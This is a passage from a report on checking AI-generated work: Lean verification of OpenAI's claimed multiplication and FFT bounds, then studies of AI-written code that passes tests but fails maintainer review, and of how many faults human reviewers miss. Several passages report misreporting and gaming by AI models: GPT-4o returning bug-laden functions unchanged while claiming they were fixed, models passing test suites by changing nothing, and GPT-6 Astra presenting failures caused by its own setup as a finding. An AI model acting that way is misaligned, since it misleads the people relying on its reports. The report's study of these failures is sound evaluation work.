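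As far as Harvey could tell, nobody had formalized the new multiplication result by October 20, and no Lean proof of it seems to have appeared by early December. The Lean proofs published since then cover related results or small parts of the argument.

### Improving on 2^−182

Other people soon raised the saving, many of them working in a public GitHub repository called integer-mult-bounds, where the saving is called κ. OpenAI's original value was 2^−182, or about 1.6 × 10^−55. On October 14, Dağlı, Dağlı and Dağlı (2026), in *Bipartite Carrier Compression and Machine-Certified Bounds in Schönhage Trilinear Multiplication Tensors*, reached about 4.131 × 10^−5, slightly above the repository's earlier 4.124 × 10^−5. Part of the construction has a width, measured in wires, and κ increases as that width shrinks. They used a computer search to find a way to remove 377,890 of about 177 million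 wires.

A week later, the GitHub user 1337isnot1337, in *Conditional κ = 0.00300105 (+4.105e-5 over #4440)*, proposed a value more than 70 times that of Dağlı and colleagues. The gain over the previous proposal was nearly as large as their entire κ.

All these improvements assume that OpenAI's framework is right, as the repository's own description states. Checking them does not check the framework. Dağlı and colleagues did use Lean, but one of their two theorems confirms the arithmetic of the wire count,

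8,146,600 + 2,300 × 36,287 + 1,771 × 48,165 = 176,906,915,

and the other confirms that the new κ is larger than the earlier one, and by a wider margin than the earlier one had gained. A pocket calculator could do the same. Neither theorem establishes that a construction with this many wires exists or that it multiplies numbers correctly. For those points the paper relies on the search program, on a separate check of 47 inequalities, and on OpenAI's proof. A reviewer who sees "verified in Lean" should therefore begin by reading the theorem.

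### A proof that came without an algorithm

Multiplying two n × n matrices entry by entry takes about n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. His method also works when the entries are themselves matrices, so doubling n multiplies the work by 7, and the running time grows like n to the power log₂ 7, or about 2.81. By 2024 more elaborate methods had lowered the exponent to about 2.371. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, reports OpenAI's claims that it lowered the exponent to 9/4 in October 2026 and proved in November that no method can go below that.

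Strassen's method is a list of instructions that a student can program in an afternoon. OpenAI's October proof, by contrast, showed that a method with about n^2.25 operations exists but, as *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) points out, did not construct the algorithms that achieve this exponent. A reader could accept every line of the proof and still be unable to use it to multiply two matrices.

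*Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) gives other specialists the human-written account of the argument that the multiplication paper lacked on October 27, as Harvey had noted. It also gives them an explicit algorithm, which they can in principle program and compare with the schoolbook method on small matrices. They can also count its operations, including the constant factors that an exponent leaves out.

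*Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* also contains an explicit method. For any γ > 0, it multiplies matrices of whole numbers in O(n^(9/4+γ)) operations by applying one fixed identity repeatedly, as Strassen did. The construction is self-contained, so the bound no longer depends on OpenAI's original argument. A second proof of the same theorem can help a reviewer more than rereading the first.

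### Rebuilding the proof for the Fourier transform

The fast Fourier transform, in use since 1965, processes N samples in about N log N operations. On November 24, 2026, OpenAI proved that the minimum is about N√(log N), apart from arbitrarily small extra powers of the logarithm. *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (Maier, 2026) describes the result and how an outsider rechecked its Lean proof.

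Within a day, a blogger called Ikesan had rebuilt the proof on an Apple M1 Max computer, which took about four hours. The rebuild contained no unfinished proofs and relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. Ikesan also compared it with a short file in which OpenAI had set out the exact theorem statements, and all 241 relevant definitions and other items matched. To check that the software did not simply accept everything, Ikesan changed the exponent in the statement from 1/2 to 1/3, and the software rejected it.

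Ikesan acknowledged the exercise's limits. It used Lean's standard checker rather than an independently written one, it needed four manual patches, and it was not the official comparison, which runs in a sealed environment on Linux. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026), by Go Check Yourself, removes the first limit for the matrix exponent. The group rebuilt OpenAI's Lean proof and ran it through two checkers, one written in C++ and one in Rust, and both accepted it.

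The reviewer's remaining job is to read the theorem statement. For the Fourier transform, the statement is short, and Maier found that it matches the paper. It concerns linear circuits, in which each operation forms a weighted sum of two earlier values. The constants can be arbitrarily large or precise, and the theorem counts only these sums. OpenAI's paper also derives a result about multiplying polynomials, which the Lean proof does not cover, so readers who need that result still have to check its derivation.

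### Why a faster method may be useless

The November theorem will change little in practice. With a million samples, replacing log N by its square root cuts the number of operations by a factor of about 4.5, so Maier puts the best possible speedup at four or five times. This estimate leaves out constant factors, which OpenAI's paper doesn't give. Real programs also spend most of their time moving data and reading memory, which the theorem doesn't account for.

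Integer multiplication has even less to gain. With κ = 0.003 and numbers of a million binary digits, (log n)^κ is about 1.009, so the new method would save less than 1% if everything else were equal. Everything else is not equal, because the saving needs many directions and huge batches. Vitalik explains that the box can use each prime only once, so its number of directions grows very slowly. The first ten primes already multiply to about 6.5 billion. Researchers call such methods galactic because they would be faster only on inputs too large to exist. The 2021 algorithm was galactic too. Henry (2025) puts its break-even point at numbers above 2^(1729^12), which have about 7 × 10^38 binary digits, far more than all the world's computers could store.

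For matrices with 10,000 rows, n^2.81 is about 170 times n^2.25, so a method with the lower exponent and modest constants would transform scientific computing. If its constant factor were a billion times Strassen's, however, it would be faster only for matrices with more than 10^16 rows. A reviewer can't tell from the exponent which case is closer to the truth, and this is a practical reason to want an explicit algorithm. The theorems still interest researchers, who now know how much further improvement is possible, but someone choosing code for a product needs the constants or, better still, a timing. Claude's rule for the grid doesn't have this problem, since it finds the routes for m = 101 about as fast as a computer can list them.

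### Authors who have to explain

Harvey spent two weeks studying one paper, and specialists now face many more papers than they can study that way. STOC is a leading conference in theoretical computer science. Its public list, *STOC 2027 Submissions*, showed 1,665 submissions in November 2026, compared with about 800 for each of the two editions before it. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the program committee says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them.

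The committee responded with experimental rules. Authors may submit at most five papers, which are public and carry their names, and both authors and reviewers may use AI. Every submission also needs a video of an author explaining the work, a rule similar to LLVM's policy that contributors must be able to answer questions about their code. The video ensures that at least one person has tried to understand the argument well enough to present it, which for the multiplication algorithm would have taken Harvey considerably longer than two weeks. It cannot show that a proof is right, and a fluent speaker may hide a gap.

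## How often does machine-written code that passes its tests fail expert review?

In a study published in March 2026 by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-generated changes that passed their tests. The study covered many changes, and the maintainers knew the projects well enough to decide whether they would accept each one. It therefore gives a better idea of how common such code is than a single example like the interval-merging function, which passed its only test with three faults in it.

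### Four maintainers and 296 pull requests

The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues (bug reports and feature requests) from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives the project as it stood before a person resolved the issue and writes its own change. An automated grader then runs tests on the result.

METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the projects. Two work on the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one on the documentation generator Sphinx, and one on the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 pull requests, covering 95 issues, generated by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

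The maintainers worked on GitHub, as they normally would, and either accepted each change or asked for more work. They also gave a main reason for each refusal and estimated how close the change was to being mergeable. METR told them that people had written some of the changes, but not which ones. Since several models had attempted the same issue, METR spread those attempts over separate rounds. It found no sign that maintainers became harsher or more lenient as the rounds went on.

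The pull requests included 47 that people had written and the projects had already merged. The maintainers approved only 68% of these, though they judged about 85% of them to be at least 80% of the way to being mergeable.

### Allowing for strict reviewers

If maintainers refuse about a third of the changes their own projects once accepted, then some of their refusals of AI code must also come from the reviewer and not the code. METR allows for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%. Suppose a model attempts 100 issues, the tests pass on 60, and the maintainers accept 24. The adjusted acceptance rate is

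24% / 0.68 = 35%.

The automated score stays at 60% because every human change passes the tests. The correction therefore narrows the gap between the two scores from 36 percentage points to 25.

In the study, the average gap between the test pass rate and the merge rate was 24.2 points after adjusting for reviewers' strictness, with a standard error of 2.7, so the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 19 to 30. Without the adjustment, it was 34.9. Together, these gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of the issues, and that maintainers would have merged about 23% before the adjustment and 33% after it. Maintainers would therefore have rejected about 60% of the passing changes on the raw figures and a little over 40% on the adjusted ones. METR's "roughly half" is a fair summary, but the share rejected depends a good deal on how one treats the reviewers' strictness.

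The division also assumes that maintainers reject good AI changes as often as good human ones and never accept a bad change. If they accepted some bad changes, the adjusted rate overstates the models' performance. The human sample is also small. With only 47 changes, the true approval rate for human changes could be anywhere from about 55% to 81%, and that uncertainty alone could put the gap at between about 16 and 30 points. There is clearly a gap, but its size is too uncertain to report to a decimal place.

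### Wrong code and untidy code

A refused change may still contain correct code. The maintainers could report that a change failed in its core function (it had bugs or did not resolve the issue), that it broke other code in the project, or that its quality was poor, for example because it was too long or ignored the project's conventions. A correct binary search with clumsy variable names would fail on quality alone. The share of passing changes with a wrong algorithm must therefore be smaller than "roughly half".

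The reasons for rejection varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more passing changes that did not do what the issue asked. They accepted Claude Opus 4's changes hardly more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but more of its changes passed the tests and failed only on quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on quality than the Anthropic models. These results hint that newer models' passing code is more often untidy than wrong, though five models are too few to be sure.

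The gap also varied by project, from 18.3 points for scikit-learn to 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Scikit-learn is the most algorithmic of the three, so its smaller gap is mildly encouraging for algorithmic code. But a single maintainer reviewed all the pytest changes, so pytest's larger gap may reflect that person's standards as much as the code.

### What the study leaves out

The human solutions to these issues changed about 17 lines on average. A change that small rarely requires choosing an algorithm, so the study has little bearing on code like the SQLite rewrite, where the problem was how the program searched a table.

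The agents had only one attempt at each issue, whereas a person would normally revise a pull request after getting review comments. METR thinks better prompting and feedback could well fix many of the problems, and it explicitly does not claim to have found a limit on what the models can do.

The maintainers also worked under somewhat artificial conditions. The issues were old, so the projects' automated checks no longer ran, and the maintainers had to take METR's word that the changes passed their tests. METR also asked them to ignore missing tests in the pull requests, which favored the models.

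The newest model in METR's study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from September 2025 and is far behind the best models of late 2026. Across all five models, the maintainers' adjusted acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automated score, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR kept only the models that led the field on release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points a year with a standard error of 12.1, which is no evidence of a trend.

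### Larger changes

METR had run a similar study in August 2025 on 18 much larger tasks, for which the human solutions changed more than 500 lines on average. METR's own staff reviewed code from a single model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and knew it was AI-generated. The agent's code often worked, but the reviewers considered none of it ready to merge, for reasons such as missing tests, poor formatting and general code quality.

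That is harsher than "roughly half", plausibly because a longer change gives a reviewer more to object to. But the earlier study had no human changes to compare against, and METR warns that the two results are not strictly comparable. Most of the complaints were also about something other than whether the algorithm was correct.

### Passing a test suite by doing nothing

Correctness was much worse in a study of C code. In *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?*, Chong, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) asked three models to redo 212 changes from the histories of eight open-source projects, including the video tool FFmpeg and the encryption library wolfSSL. The changes were 187 bug fixes, with a median length of 4 lines, and 25 small features. (These are not the same 212 changes that Patel and colleagues used to study missed defects.)

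Each model received the file and the developer's description of the change. The researchers ran the project's test suite on the result where they could. Two PhD students then independently compared every generated change with the human version and traced how the generated code would handle an input that triggers the bug. They agreed on every verdict.

GPT-4o's code passed the test suite in 124 of the 143 cases where the researchers could run one. Seven of the eight projects had a test suite, and the students judged only 60 of GPT-4o's changes to those seven projects correct, so at least 64 of the 124 passing changes were wrong by their judgment. Most of these were in FFmpeg, where GPT-4o passed all 56 test runs but the students judged only 10 of its 75 changes correct. Without FFmpeg, at least 18 of the 68 passing changes were wrong.

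This happens because existing tests usually don't catch the bugs that have survived in a project. If the developer who fixed a bug didn't add a test for it, the suite passes with or without the fix. Some models therefore passed by returning the file unchanged.

One of the bugs was in Collections-C, a library of data structures. Its hash table, which stores values under keys, permits an empty key, and the code could crash when looking up another key that belonged in the same position. A reviewer would call this an edge case. A human fixed it by checking for the empty key before comparing keys. GPT-4o returned all three affected functions unchanged, along with a claim that they were fixed. In another project, a function leaked memory at two points, and GPT-4o repaired only one.

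SWE-bench Verified is a fairer test in this respect, because its tests check the specific issue. The comparison suggests that a reviewer check whether any test in a passing suite fails on the old code before giving the suite any weight. If none does, a pass shows at most that the change has not broken anything the suite covers.

The percentages are of limited use today. GPT-4o is an old model, and the other two (Ministral 3 with 14 billion parameters and Qwen3-Coder with 30 billion) were small enough to run on a laptop. None of the models could revise its work. The inspectors were not maintainers of the projects, but they could see the human fix, which gave them a good basis for judging whether a four-line change was right.

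### Tests that reject correct code

Tests can also reject correct code. Suppose a test for the merging function expects the tuple `(1, 6)` and a solution returns the list `[1, 6]`. Both represent the same interval, and the request didn't require either type, but Python treats them as unequal, so the test fails.

Chong and colleagues found a case that could easily produce a test that rejects correct code. A developer of jansson, a library for the common data format JSON, had added a function that counts the elements of an object. According to its description, the function returns 0 when the input is not an object, but the developer's code returns −1. The code from all three models was written to return 0, as described, but failed to compile for an unrelated reason. Even if it had worked, a benchmark that took its expected answers from the developer's code would have marked it wrong.

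OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit that looked for broken tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified. An automated filter checked the instructions, tests and model attempts for all 731 public tasks and flagged 286 as possibly broken. Agents then investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decision on each. Separately, five experienced software engineers reviewed every flagged task. The agents and researcher judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and the engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%).

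OpenAI sorted the defects into four main types. Some tests were too strict and rejected working solutions for not matching details that weren't in the instructions. Some instructions left out requirements that the tests checked. Other instructions were misleading about the behavior the tests required. Finally, some tests checked too little, so an incomplete solution could pass. The engineers assigned this last type to 9.4% of the benchmark, but the agents assigned it to only 4.1%.

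So an automated score can be too low or too high, and the errors may not cancel out. The best models' score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If about 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed broken tasks that make up at least a tenth of the benchmark. It may have passed them with incomplete solutions, or by guessing or remembering details that the instructions left out. OpenAI has withdrawn its recommendation to use the benchmark.

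The audit is somewhat relevant to METR's study, which assumed that maintainers would reject every change that failed the automated tests. METR checked this assumption by showing maintainers 31 failing changes covering 27 issues, and found that the tests had wrongly rejected a valid change for only one issue. That is reassuring, but METR did not pick the changes at random, and OpenAI had earlier stopped trusting SWE-bench Verified because of design problems and because models had seen some of its content in training. Counting wrongly rejected solutions as valid would raise both of METR's scores for a model, so it would not necessarily close the gap between them.

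### The models of late 2026

No one seems to have published a repeat of METR's blind review with current models. The newer evidence measures related things, and most of it isn't specific to algorithms.

METR's update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), measures time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. In November 2026, the best public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. They also usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimization tasks.

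Such figures depend heavily on how success is scored. In its March study, METR estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of about 50 minutes when scored by automated tests, but only 8 minutes when scored by maintainers. METR considers these estimates unstable because most of the tasks were short, so dividing 27 hours by six would not give a reliable time horizon under expert review. The 27-hour figure is also not evidence that a maintainer would merge the code.

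METR also gave the newer models work with no checkable answer, such as designing new evaluations of AI systems. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review.

Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave six models regular tasks at the research group Epoch AI, such as planning research and designing graphics. They scored the output against a list of requirements, using the standard Epoch sets for its own employees. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected every one of these pieces of work or sent it back for revision. The models were better at well-defined tasks, including coding and data analysis, than at open-ended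 ones. Epoch had dropped a basic charting task from the evaluation because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try.

One of the failures involved an undocumented assumption. GPT-6 Astra was running a pilot experiment on other models and set their token budget, the limit on how much text each could produce, so low that 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models' abilities. The code presumably ran without errors, and it took someone who knew how such experiments work to see that the setup was at fault.

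The overall verdict also holds for newer models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested those two models and four others on Epoch's tasks, and none met the employee standard. The results are useful evidence of the quality of current models' finished work, but much of that work isn't code, so they can't replace METR's figure.

FrontierCode, a benchmark from the company Cognition, comes closer. Models must solve difficult coding tasks while meeting the standards of a production code base. Vellum's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5 Benchmarks Explained* cites figures that Anthropic reported in June 2026. On the hardest set of tasks, Claude Fable 5 scored 29.3%, Claude Opus 4.8 13.4% and GPT-5.5 5.7%. A low score can mean either that the code didn't work or that it worked but fell short of the standards. These models also have successors now.

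### Evidence from projects that merge the code

Another approach is to follow generated code after a project has accepted it. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Barnett, 2026) tracked 6,774 merged pull requests from five coding agents and 5,044 from people, in the same popular projects over the same period. The agents' changes had 1.62 times the odds of needing a later fix. If 10% of the human changes needed one, about 15% of the agents' changes would. Agents and people may have worked on different kinds of problems, so the ratio doesn't measure code quality alone. But it is based on actual repairs, so a complaint about variable names would be unlikely to count.

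Rejections in real projects are harder to interpret. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Vanderose, 2026) examined changes that maintainers had flagged as low-quality AI output. Projects rarely merged these changes and typically closed them within three days, mostly without giving a reason. The reasons maintainers did give ranged from failed builds to "looks AI to me". Counting all of these rejections as failed reviews would mix broken programs with ones that nobody had examined closely.

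### Slow code, missing cases and unstated assumptions

None of these studies reports how many passing changes failed review because the algorithm was slow, missed a case or relied on an unstated assumption. METR's categories don't correspond to these three problems. A maintainer could file a needlessly quadratic loop under quality, or under core function if it made the program unusable. A missing case would probably count as a core failure, but so would a completely wrong method. Chong and colleagues separated partial fixes from wrong ones, which catches some missing cases, but they did not time the code. Patel and colleagues isolated defects that the original developers had missed, but they used tests to find them in the models' code, so their figures don't show what a reviewer would have noticed.

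*Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* (Lamb, 2026) is a maintainer's account of reviewing code for Apache DataFusion, an open-source program that runs database queries. The project had about 300 open pull requests in the summer of 2026 and 500 by mid-October. Lamb often sees AI-generated code that works as written but doesn't help the project, because it addresses the wrong problem, addresses a problem nobody has, or treats a symptom and not its cause. Lamb adds that all three faults are also common in code written by people.

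One of Lamb's examples concerns subqueries, which are queries inside other queries. Several contributors submitted patches to the code that plans how to run them, each adding a special case for a new kind of query. Every patch also introduced several bugs that made DataFusion return wrong results. A reviewer looking at one patch at a time could easily have approved it, because it handled the query it was written for. The maintainers stopped accepting the patches and began work on a design that handles subqueries in general.

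## How many faults do human reviewers miss?

The maintainers in METR's study judged whether each change was good enough to merge, but nobody had a complete list of the faults in those changes, so the study can't show how many the maintainers missed. Measuring that requires code whose faults the researchers already know. In a 1980s experiment that used such code, programmers missed about half of the faults.

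### Reading compared with testing

Basili and Selby (1985), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies*, recruited 32 professional programmers from NASA and the contractor Computer Sciences Corporation, and 42 advanced students. The participants checked small programs, such as a text formatter and a database of references, which contained 34 faults in all. At least 19 were the original programmers' mistakes, and the researchers planted some of the others.

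Each participant checked three programs, using a different method for each:

- **Code reading.** The reader worked out what each small part of the program did, combined these into a description of the whole, and compared it with the specification. Readers never ran the program.
- **Functional testing.** The tester chose inputs from the specification, including boundary values, and ran the program without seeing its code.
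- **Structural testing.** The tester used the code to choose inputs that together ran every line, then compared the outputs with the specification.

In Basili and Selby's study, the professionals found an average of 5.1 faults per program by reading, 4.5 by functional testing and 3.3 by structural testing. The reported differences between methods imply detection rates of roughly 60%, 50% and 39%, respectively. The students found no more faults by reading than by functional testing. Across all participants and methods, the average detection rate was 50%.

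The methods also found different kinds of fault. These rates combine professionals and students:

| Kind of fault | Code reading | Functional testing | Structural testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interface (a wrong assumption about something outside the function) | 47% | 31% | 25% |
| Control (the program takes the wrong path) | 43% | 67% | 49% |
| Computation (a wrong calculation) | 71% | 64% | 59% |
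| All faults | 54% | 55% | 41% |

Interface faults are close to what this report calls undocumented assumptions. For example, the database program used the key "ZZZ" to mark the end of its input, so it ignored a valid record with that key and everything after it. A reader can see the key in the code, but a tester would have to enter it by chance. Functional testers did better on control faults, probably because many of these produced output that looked wrong, such as an extra blank before the first word.

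People who run a program can still miss its failures. The testers' inputs made 68% of the faults visible in the output, but the testers reported only 70% of those, so they overlooked about a fifth of all the faults even though the output showed them.

The exact percentages may not apply to modern reviews because the programs had no comments, the professionals' versions were in Fortran, and the readers had been trained in a more demanding method than most reviewers use. Basili and Selby also cite two earlier experiments with different results. In Hetzel's, reading did worse than functional testing, while Myers found no difference between testing and three-person reviews. The finding that a careful reader misses a large share of the faults is more reliable than the ranking of the methods.

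### How much reviewers think they have found

After each session, Basili and Selby asked the professionals what percentage of the faults they thought they had found. On average, they estimated 75% but had found 50%. They also believed that functional testing was the most effective method, although they had found more faults by reading the code.

Readers were better than testers at judging their own performance. The correlation between estimated and actual percentages was 0.79 for code reading and 0.57 for structural testing, and there was no significant correlation for functional testing. Readers who thought they had done badly usually had, but they may still have been overconfident, because the correlation would be just as high if every reader had guessed 20 points too high. Having to describe what each part of a program does may show readers which parts they don't understand.

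### What ordinary reviews find

Most comments in everyday reviews are about how easy the code is to maintain rather than wrong behavior. Mäntylä and Lassenius (2009), in *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, classified 388 findings from nine industrial reviews and 371 from 23 student reviews. About 75% of them led to code that was easier to understand or change, for instance through better structure, without affecting what the software visibly did. *Modern Code Reviews in Open-source Projects* found the same 75:25 split among more than 1,400 changes made to reviewed code in two projects.

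These studies count only the problems reviewers found, so they can't show what share was missed. Code that has already passed its tests may contain more awkward structure than bugs. But comments about names and layout are weak evidence that the reviewer has checked the algorithm.

*Primers or Reminders?* (Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli, 2020) reports an experiment with 85 developers, some of whom could see an existing review comment about a bug. If the comment was about a type of bug that reviewers don't normally consider, those who saw it were more likely to find another bug of that type. Comments about familiar types made no difference, and seeing a comment did not affect whether reviewers found other types of bug.

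That result gives some support to a checklist that names unusual faults, such as mishandling an input that a program can read only once. It gives less support to a general instruction like "check for errors", which reviewers would try to do anyway. However, Spadini and colleagues tested a comment, not a checklist, and reviewers may skim a long list that appears with every change.

### Does it help to know that a machine wrote the code?

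No experiment seems to have compared how many known faults reviewers find in AI-written code with how many they find in equally faulty code written by people. The closest experiments change what reviewers believe about the code's author.

Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*, asked 385 participants to accept or reject a proposed code revision. Some revisions were correct and others wrong, and a label attributed each to a person or to AI. The label had no statistically supported effect on the decisions, though a small effect could still exist. Judging one short revision is also easier than searching a whole change for faults.

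In *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues tracked the eye movements of 32 practitioners as they reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines each. People had written all the code before ChatGPT existed, but some passages carried a label attributing them to a fictional AI tool. Each passage had the label for only some participants.

The participants looked at labeled code for longer. On one 25-line passage, the label added about 15 seconds, or 60%. The researchers measured thoroughness by the length of eye movements, since shorter movements suggest line-by-line reading rather than skimming. That length did not change, although many participants said they had read the labeled code more thoroughly. The files contained planted faults, but the researchers did not score who found them, so it is unclear whether the extra time helped.

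Older experiments give mixed results on how reviewers respond when code is labeled as machine-written. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, summarize one in which 37 students accepted changes labeled as machine-made slightly less often. In another, with 28 participants, those told that a language model had written the code put more effort into some kinds of checking and performed better on some measures than those who were not told. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) adds that developers in a 28-person laboratory study, apparently the same one, could not reliably recognize machine-written code by themselves, so a label may give reviewers information they could not get from the code.

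Developers say they treat AI-written code differently. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners, and 64.9% reported initially trusting AI-authored pull requests less than human-authored ones. If doubts remained at the end of a review, 43.9% said they would block an AI-authored change, compared with 19.4% for a human-authored one. These answers are self-reported, and the eye-tracking study is a reason not to assume they describe how developers actually behave.

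Reviewers may also become less cautious over time. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI agents' pull requests on GitHub, covering 11,429 reviews. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in each reviewer's earlier reviews to 36.8% in their later ones. The average number of comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 in the first tenth of their reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth. The code changes under review did not get smaller, and approval of human pull requests in the same projects fell over the same months.

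Yu and colleagues think habit explains this better than justified trust, because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. That argument is not very strong, because better code would also receive more approvals and fewer comments, and the agents were updated during the study. They had no direct measure of the code's quality and acknowledge that they can't rule out that it improved.

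### Experience, complexity and time

Experience helped moderately in Basili and Selby's study. The most expert professionals, with 15 years' experience on average, found 5.0 faults per program. The least expert, with about six years, found 3.9. The middle group found 4.2, which was not significantly more than the least expert. Years of experience correlated more strongly with faults found per hour (0.41) than with total faults found (0.22).

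Knowing the code may matter more than years in the job. For example, Vendetect's author knew that its recursion was shallow. None of these experiments tested this, because all the participants were reading unfamiliar programs. The survey *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) found that developers were less willing to accept AI-generated revisions without further explanation, even after automated checks had passed. It found no evidence that this reluctance depended on review experience.

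Of the factors that lead reviewers to miss faults, complexity has the clearest recent evidence. In a study by Singh and colleagues, participants given more complex code accepted wrong revisions more often than those given simpler code. Longer code is not necessarily more complex. Fifty lines of unit conversions may be easier to check than a five-line binary search.

None of these experiments varied how much time reviewers had, so they can't show how many more faults people miss under time pressure. Yu and colleagues found that the median wait for a review grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours between a reviewer's earlier and later reviews. This could be a sign of growing backlogs, but it doesn't measure how long anyone spent reading the changes.

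### Spinellis: reviewers don't know what they don't understand

In *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* (2026), the software engineering researcher Diomidis Spinellis argues that reviewing AI-generated code requires a better understanding of a system than writing code without AI. Programmers who change unfamiliar code by hand usually get stuck if they don't understand it, so doing the work tests their understanding. Reviewers can approve a generated change that has passed its automated checks without any such test. They have to judge their own understanding, which people do badly.

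Spinellis points to the illusion of explanatory depth, the tendency to think we understand how something works in much more detail than we do. In the original study, researchers asked students to explain devices such as a can opener, a sewing machine and a photocopier. The illusion is stronger for explanations than for facts or procedures, and understanding an algorithm means being able to explain it. Someone reviewing the binary search from earlier in this report might recognize the algorithm, feel sure of how it works, and never check what happens when one candidate remains.

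A language model's code looks plausible even when it is wrong, whereas a person's mistake may stand out to a reviewer who thinks differently. People also tend to trust automated systems too readily, and this automation bias leads them to accept wrong suggestions and overlook problems the system failed to handle.

The 1980s professionals found half the faults but thought they had found three quarters, which supports the claim about self-knowledge. But people had written that code, so overconfidence is a problem for code review in general, not just of AI-generated code. Spinellis also infers that junior programmers are at greater risk, which fits the finding that the least expert professionals found fewer faults.

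The evidence for automation bias, the tendency to trust code more because a machine wrote it, is weaker. Such a bias should have made Singh's participants accept more wrong revisions when these were labelled as AI-written, but the label had no supported effect. Most of Rahman's respondents reported less trust in AI-authored changes. Bias could still develop after months of good experiences, which might explain the rising approval rates. Whether faults in generated code are harder to see remains untested, because Khojah and colleagues used only human code and Singh and colleagues varied only the label.

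Spinellis ends by advising reviewers to be even more vigilant. The eye-tracking study suggests that this may not help much, since the participants who intended to read more carefully mostly spent more time looking.

### Depierre: there isn't enough attention to go around

Thomas Depierre, a software consultant, objects to the common advice to treat an AI assistant like an intern and review everything it writes. In *Reviewing AI Code Is Not A Viable Argument* (2026), Depierre relies on two limits from research on code review. Reviewers find little more after about an hour, however much code remains, and reviews faster than 400 lines an hour are rarely effective. Depierre guesses that most people can manage about two such sessions a day, or 800 lines.

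At that rate, one person would have needed more than three weeks to review the 13,000-line pull request that OCaml's maintainers rejected. The limits are approximate. The blog Entropic Thoughts, citing a 2010 book, gives a slower pace of under 50 lines per ten minutes, at which a reviewer finds roughly one defect every ten minutes during the first hour.

Basili and Selby's results suggest that even these speeds are optimistic for difficult code. Their professionals spent an average of 2.75 hours per session on programs of 147 to 365 lines, or about 80 lines an hour, and the readers still missed about 40% of the faults. Participants who spent longer did not tend to find more faults. Depierre's one-hour limit would predict this, but the slower participants may also have been less skilled.

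Depierre also cites tentative evidence that people who review AI-generated code find fewer defects but are more confident that they found them all. The experiments above don't establish this. Rahman and colleagues describe a related study in which 47 people did security-related programming tasks. Those with an AI assistant wrote less secure code and were more confident that it was secure, but they were writing code rather than reviewing someone else's.

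The main argument does not depend on that claim. Suppose a model writes 1,000 lines containing ten faults and the reviewer finds half. Five faults remain, so the code is still somewhat unreliable. If a better model makes one fault per 1,000 lines, the same reviewer leaves an average of half a fault. Review removes a proportion of the faults, so the number left depends heavily on how many there were to begin with. Depierre wrote the essay nearly a year before publishing it, and models have improved a great deal since. But a team that uses the better model to produce ten times as much code ends up with as many faults as before, even if it can review all of that code.

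### Review as one layer among several

Testing finds some of the faults that readers miss, so the usual advice is not to rely on review alone. In Basili and Selby's study, a reader found 43% of control faults and a functional tester found 67%. If they missed faults independently, together they would find 81%. Under the same assumption, together they would find 63% of interface faults and miss more than a third.

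These estimates are optimistic because some faults are hard for everyone to find. Two readers who each find 60% of the faults on average would together find 84% if their misses were independent. But suppose half of the faults are easy and half are hard, and each reader has a 90% chance of finding an easy one and a 30% chance of finding a hard one. Together they would find 99% of the easy faults and 51% of the hard ones, or 75% overall, and nearly all the faults they missed would be hard ones.

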